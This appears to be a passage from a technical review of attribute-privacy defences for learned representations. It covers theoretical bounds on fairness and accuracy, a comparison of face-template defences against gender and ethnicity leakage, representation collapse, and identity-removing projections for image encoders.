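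$$\mathrm{Err}_A+\mathrm{Err}_B\;\ge\;|0.7-q|+|q-0.3|\;\ge\;0.4$$

The two error rates therefore sum to at least 40 percentage points, so at least one group has an error rate of 20% or more. Zhao and Gordon (2019) prove this for every encoder and classifier in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*. The minimum sum equals the difference between the groups' base rates, the shares of people for whom the correct answer is "yes". If the base rates are equal, the proof gives no minimum above zero.

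The groups need not share the errors evenly. An encoder that knew the correct answers could reach the minimum by changing 20 of every 100 answers in group A from "yes" to "no" and 20 of every 100 in group B from "no" to "yes". It could also change none in group A and 40 of every 100 in group B. If only a tenth of the people belonged to group B, overall accuracy would then be 96%, which would hide the 60% accuracy for group B.

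Most defences leave some information about the group in the code, which lowers the minimum. Zhao and Gordon subtract the total variation distance between the two groups' codes, which is the same as the advantage of the best possible attacker:

$$\mathrm{Err}_A+\mathrm{Err}_B\;\ge\;0.4-\mathrm{Adv}$$

An attacker with 60% balanced accuracy has an advantage of 0.2, so the minimum falls to 20 points. At 70% the minimum is zero, because an attacker who knew only the correct answer to the task could guess the group that accurately.

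The formula can also be used to check published results. Suppose a paper reported error rates of 10% in both groups of this example and found that the attackers it tested did no better than chance. The errors would sum to only 20 points, so some untested attacker must have an advantage of at least 0.2.

For difficult tasks, the minimum error for private codes may be no higher than the error an undefended network already makes. Zhao and Gordon trained networks on census records to predict whether someone earns at least $50,000 a year, which was true of 31.0% of the men and 11.3% of the women. If the codes are independent of gender, the error rates for men and women must sum to at least 19.7 points, but the undefended network's already summed to 27.5.

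Adversarial training still increased the network's errors, mostly when the privacy weight was raised tenfold. Before that increase, training had reduced the difference between how often the network predicted a high income for men and for women from 18.9 to 3.2 points, while the sum of the errors rose only to 29.5. The tenfold increase reduced the difference by another 0.4 points but raised the sum to 36.0. These figures describe the network's predictions, so an attacker with the codes might still have learned more about gender than the predictions reveal.

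### The bound for accuracy against obfuscation

Zhao and colleagues, who include Gordon, derived a bound specifically for attribute inference. If $\mathrm{Acc}_0$ and $\mathrm{Acc}_1$ are the task accuracies for people without and with the attribute, then

$$\mathrm{Acc}_0+\mathrm{Acc}_1\;\le\;2-\tfrac{1}{3}D_{\mathrm{JS}}(Y_0,Y_1)+\mathrm{Adv}$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures on a scale from 0 to 1 how much the distribution of correct answers differs between the two groups. The more it differs, the lower the maximum possible accuracy at a given advantage.

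The bound assumes that the task and the attribute each have two values, although Zhao and colleagues consider it straightforward to extend to more. It also assumes that the encoder is deterministic and that the task classifier receives only the code. The attacker's advantage is the largest that any classifier could achieve from the code, with no other information about the person.

In the 70/30 example, the divergence is about 0.12. With an advantage of zero, the bound implies only that the error rates sum to at least 4 points, and a second version in the same paper raises this to about 6. Both bounds are correct but much weaker than the 40 points from the base-rate argument, so a small bound of this kind does not mean that the loss of accuracy will be small.

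### Attackers who know the correct answer

Codes that are independent of the group can still reveal it to someone who learns the correct answer to the task. The encoder in the earlier example changes 20 answers in each group, but it changes "yes" to "no" only in group A. A person whose correct answer is "yes" but whose code indicates "no" must therefore belong to group A. The threat model of the Gaussian Privacy Protector includes such an attacker, who sees the task labels.

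Protection against this attacker requires the codes to have the same distribution in each group among people with the same correct answer. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026), a paper on fairness, proves that if the groups' base rates differ, a code that meets this condition and is also independent of the group overall is useless for the task.

Under the stricter condition, group A's codes are a mixture of 70% "yes" codes and 30% "no" codes, and group B's are the same two kinds in the opposite proportions. The mixtures can match only if "yes" codes and "no" codes have the same distribution, in which case they contain no information about the answer. Codes that only partly hide the group can still be useful, but the more the base rates differ, the more the codes must reveal about the group to be equally useful.

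### The special case of face templates

Face recognition is an extreme case of correlation between the task and the private attribute, because knowing who someone is also reveals their gender. A face template that identifies people perfectly therefore cannot hide gender, although a very accurate but imperfect one could in principle.

A hypothetical encoder pairs 5,000 women with 5,000 men, one to one, and gives both members of each pair the same template. Gender then cannot be inferred from the template. The system accepts every genuine comparison, and each person falsely matches only one of the 9,999 others, a false match rate of about one in ten thousand. No practical encoder could pair people it has never seen so exactly, but the example shows that the unavoidable loss of accuracy can be tiny. The much larger losses in experiments reflect the limits of current methods.

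### Ten face defences at equal leakage

Öztürk and colleagues compared TEMPER with ten earlier defences, using embeddings from the same face recogniser for all. They trained the defences and the attackers on VGGFace2, which has about 3.1 million photos of 8,631 people. They measured recognition and gender leakage on IJB-C, a collection of photos and video frames of 3,531 people, and ethnicity leakage on RFW.

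The attackers were of four types: a neural network with four hidden layers, logistic regression, a nearest-neighbour search and a support vector classifier that can separate groups with curved boundaries. Leakage is the highest balanced accuracy any attacker achieved.

Each defence has settings that trade recognition accuracy for privacy. The table shows the highest true match rate each defence achieved within each leakage limit, when the system accepts one in a thousand comparisons between different people. A dash means no setting met the limit. Without a defence, the true match rate was 97.6%, gender leakage was 96.0% and ethnicity leakage was 90.0%.

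| Method | Gender leakage up to 52.5% | Gender leakage up to 60% | Gender leakage up to 70% | Ethnicity leakage up to 27.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEMPER | 82.4% | 94.2% | 95.2% | 79.6% |
| FaRM | 76.7% | 80.0% | 84.6% | – |
| PE-MIU | 64.7% | 87.9% | 94.6% | – |
| Multi-IVE | 15.7% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 20.8% |
| DVPF | 8.2% | 32.7% | 65.8% | 8.1% |
| IVE | – | 79.3% | 87.2% | – |
| PFRNet | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
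| Leading principal components only | 5.1% | 82.3% | 82.3% | 37.3% |

FaRM is a four-layer network, first developed for text, that makes the entries of the templates as uncorrelated as possible within each group. IVE deletes the entries of the embedding that are most useful for predicting the attribute, and Multi-IVE does the same with principal components. PE-MIU shuffles blocks of the template without removing any information. The other four defences (LEACE, INLP, SensitiveNets and PASS) never reduced gender leakage to 70%. PFRNet's true match rate was less than 0.1% whenever leakage was below 92%.

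For TEMPER, most of the loss in accuracy came at the strictest privacy limit. Lowering the limit on gender leakage to 60% reduced the true match rate by 3.4 points, and lowering it further to 52.5% reduced it by another 11.8. At the 52.5% limit, the system rejected 17.6% of genuine comparisons, about seven times as many as without a defence.

The accuracy loss also depends on how strict the recognition test is. On LFW, where the system decides whether two photos show the same person, accuracy fell only from 99.8% with the original embeddings to 97.2% with TEMPER when gender leakage was near chance. On IJB-C, with one false match allowed in ten thousand, the true match rate within the 52.5% limit fell from 96.3% to 71.0%.

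The TEMPER setting that scored 94.2% on IJB-C scored only 75.4% on RFW, where the original embeddings scored 96.8%. RFW pairs strangers from the same ethnic group and compares single photos, whereas an IJB-C template can combine several images. Only 12 pairs of strangers determine RFW's threshold, so the exact figure is uncertain.

With the setting chosen for the 60% limit on gender leakage, the system wrongly rejected genuine comparisons more often for women (7.8%) than for men (4.5%).

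### How far to trust the ranking

Öztürk and colleagues rank their own method first, and some of their choices may have helped it. PFRNet and SensitiveNets have no public code, so they rebuilt both from the published descriptions. They also chose each method's best settings using the test data, which favours methods with more settings. For gender, TEMPER had 35 settings, FaRM had 15 and PE-MIU had 5.

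The cut-off also affects the comparison. One TEMPER setting with a true match rate of 88.2% had a leakage of 52.5% after rounding, but is missing from the first column, presumably because the exact figure was just over the limit. Someone who needed the lowest measured leakage would choose FaRM, whose most private setting leaked 51.0%, less than any TEMPER setting, with a true match rate of 66.8%.

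TEMPER's lead is unlikely to be due to chance. Öztürk and colleagues resampled the people in IJB-C 1,000 times and found that the lead over the second-best method was statistically significant at every limit. Repeating the training for four settings changed the true match rate by at most 0.4 points.

The ethnicity result is less robust. When attackers trained on half of the people in RFW, every tested TEMPER setting leaked more than 27.5%. The 79.6% in the last column therefore applies only to attackers who train on VGGFace2.

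Leakage figures from different papers can be ranked together only if the papers used the same attackers. PFRNet hid gender well from logistic regression in its original evaluation, but not from the stronger attackers used here. A defence that leaks 60% against four kinds of attacker may protect people better than one that leaks 55% against logistic regression alone. Comparing them requires running the same attackers on both.

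DVPF's original evaluation allowed one false match in ten comparisons between strangers, a hundred times the rate in the table above, so its true match rates cannot be compared with the table's.

### What shortening the template achieves on its own

The last row of the table is a control that keeps only the leading principal components of each embedding, without using labels for the attribute it is supposed to hide. If a trained defence does no better than this control, it has gained nothing from its attribute labels.

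Several trained defences did worse than two simple controls tested by Öztürk and colleagues. One control kept the leading principal components, and the other kept randomly chosen entries. For gender leakage between 54.6% and 91.0%, the controls gave a better combination of leakage and true match rate than every setting of DVPF, IVE, Multi-IVE and PASS, except for three IVE settings.

| Principal components kept | True match rate | Gender leakage |
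|---|---|---|
| All 512 entries (no defence) | 97.6% | 96.0% |
| 128 | 97.0% | 93.4% |
| 42 | 92.0% | 70.7% |
| 22 | 82.3% | 58.4% |

The length of the template matters more than which directions it keeps, at least when the choice ignores the labels. At the same length, using random entries instead of the principal components lowered the true match rate by at most 6 points and changed leakage by at most 5 points.

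Labels do reduce leakage when the number of components is fixed. When Multi-IVE used labels to choose which 128 components to keep, gender leakage was 75.2%, compared with 93.4% for the leading 128. But the true match rate also fell, to 90.2%. Keeping only the leading 42 components, which requires no labels, gave lower leakage and a higher true match rate than the 128 chosen with labels.

Shortening the template is not competitive on its own when gender leakage must be close to chance. Reducing leakage to 52.5% or lower this way requires a template so short that at most 5.1% of genuine comparisons succeed. Training against a classifier is valuable here. With a 22-entry template, TEMPER lowered leakage from the 58.4% in the table to 52.2%, although more than 80% of its total reduction still came from shortening the template.

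Principal components defend some kinds of data poorly. Zhao and colleagues tested nine methods of hiding attributes in census records and face photos, and principal components were among the least effective, while several forms of adversarial training did much better. How much a shorter code hides depends on the data and on how many components it keeps, so a control has to cover a range of code lengths, as it did in the face comparison.

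### Representation collapse

A defence can also achieve low leakage by making everyone's template almost the same. An attacker then learns nothing about gender, but the system can no longer tell people apart. Öztürk and colleagues call this representation collapse.

Comparing the cosine similarity of templates from the same person with that of templates from different people revealed that the embeddings had collapsed. In the original embeddings, the two averages differed by 0.741. With DVPF at its highest privacy weight, both were 0.995, so almost any two templates looked like a match. PFRNet also collapsed at its highest weight. In both cases, gender leakage was near chance and the true match rate was below 0.1%.

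Collapse can also be partial. DVPF's 8.2% in the first column of the comparison comes from a setting where the two averages still differed by 0.055. An operator can compensate for high similarity between strangers by raising the threshold, as long as templates of the same person remain even more similar. In a TEMPER setting with gender leakage near chance, the averages differed by 0.743, as much as without a defence.

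A collapsed defence would rank among the best in a table that listed only leakage, so a low leakage figure means little unless the same templates also pass a demanding recognition test.

### Removing identity with a linear projection

Hiding identity should reduce accuracy much less when the task does not depend on identity. *From Measurement to Mitigation* (George, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four general image encoders that were not trained to recognise faces: CLIP, which matches images with text, DINOv2, DINOv3, and SSCD, which detects copied images. Companies use such encoders to find duplicate or manipulated pictures, including where privacy rules restrict face recognition. The researchers work at Persona, which sells identity verification.

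Their method needs no autoencoder. It has four steps:

1. Average the embeddings of each person in a labelled set. They used 320 people with 20 photos each.
2. Subtract the overall average, which leaves the differences between people.
3. Find the $r$ directions in which these differences are largest, and collect them in a matrix $U_r$. They used 256 directions for DINOv2 and 192 for the others.
4. Remove those directions from every embedding $z$ and scale the result to length 1:

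$$\tilde z=\frac{(I-U_rU_r^{\top})\,z}{\lVert (I-U_rU_r^{\top})\,z\rVert}$$

An operator computes the matrix once and then needs only one multiplication per image. This makes it a useful baseline for any autoencoder meant to hide identity in such embeddings, although George and colleagues did not include one in their comparison.

The leakage test used a linear attacker trained to decide whether two embeddings show the same person. The 80 people in the test were absent from both the attacker's training data and the projection's. The table shows the share of same-person pairs that the attacker found in CelebA photos, at a nominal rate of one false match in ten thousand. It also shows how much of its original accuracy each encoder kept on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, when a nearest-neighbour classifier used the embeddings.

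| Encoder | Genuine pairs found, before → after | ImageNet accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 19.8% → 13.0% | 98.3% |
| DINOv2 | 5.7% → 4.4% | 100.1% |
| DINOv3 | 6.8% → 2.8% | 97.3% |
| SSCD | 9.8% → 4.4% | 85.4% |

The dedicated face recogniser ArcFace scored 94.0% in the same test, so the general encoders revealed far less about identity to begin with. Removing that identity information lowered ImageNet accuracy only slightly for three of the four. SSCD lost more, but it is designed to detect copies rather than recognise objects, and its performance at that task fell by only a few percent.

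The paper overstates the protection when it describes the remaining leakage as near chance. The attacker still found 13.0% of the genuine pairs in CLIP's embeddings, compared with 0.01% by chance. The projection worked better for CLIP on photos from VGGFace2, where it reduced the share found from 14.1% to 2.3%. The projection removes the directions that separate the 320 people in the labelled set, but new people may also differ in other directions.

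The exact percentages are unreliable too. The CelebA test had only about 6,400 pairs of strangers, so the smallest false match rate it could measure was 1.6 in ten thousand, which is higher than the rate given in the results. Another analysis in the same paper, apparently under the same conditions, gives 7.3% for CLIP before the projection and 3.5% after it.

George and colleagues also trained a neural network as an attacker. It found 26.9% of genuine pairs in CLIP's original embeddings and 0.5% after the projection. The linear attacker found 13.0% in the same projected embeddings, so the neural network must have missed information that a simpler attacker could use. Its low score is therefore not strong evidence that the projection protects against nonlinear attacks.

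The projection was not applied to face recognisers, where it would remove the differences between people's faces that recognition needs. Object classifiers don't need those differences, so the small loss of accuracy on ImageNet can't be used to predict the loss from protecting a face template. A face recogniser has to keep the differences while hiding an attribute that is closely related to them.
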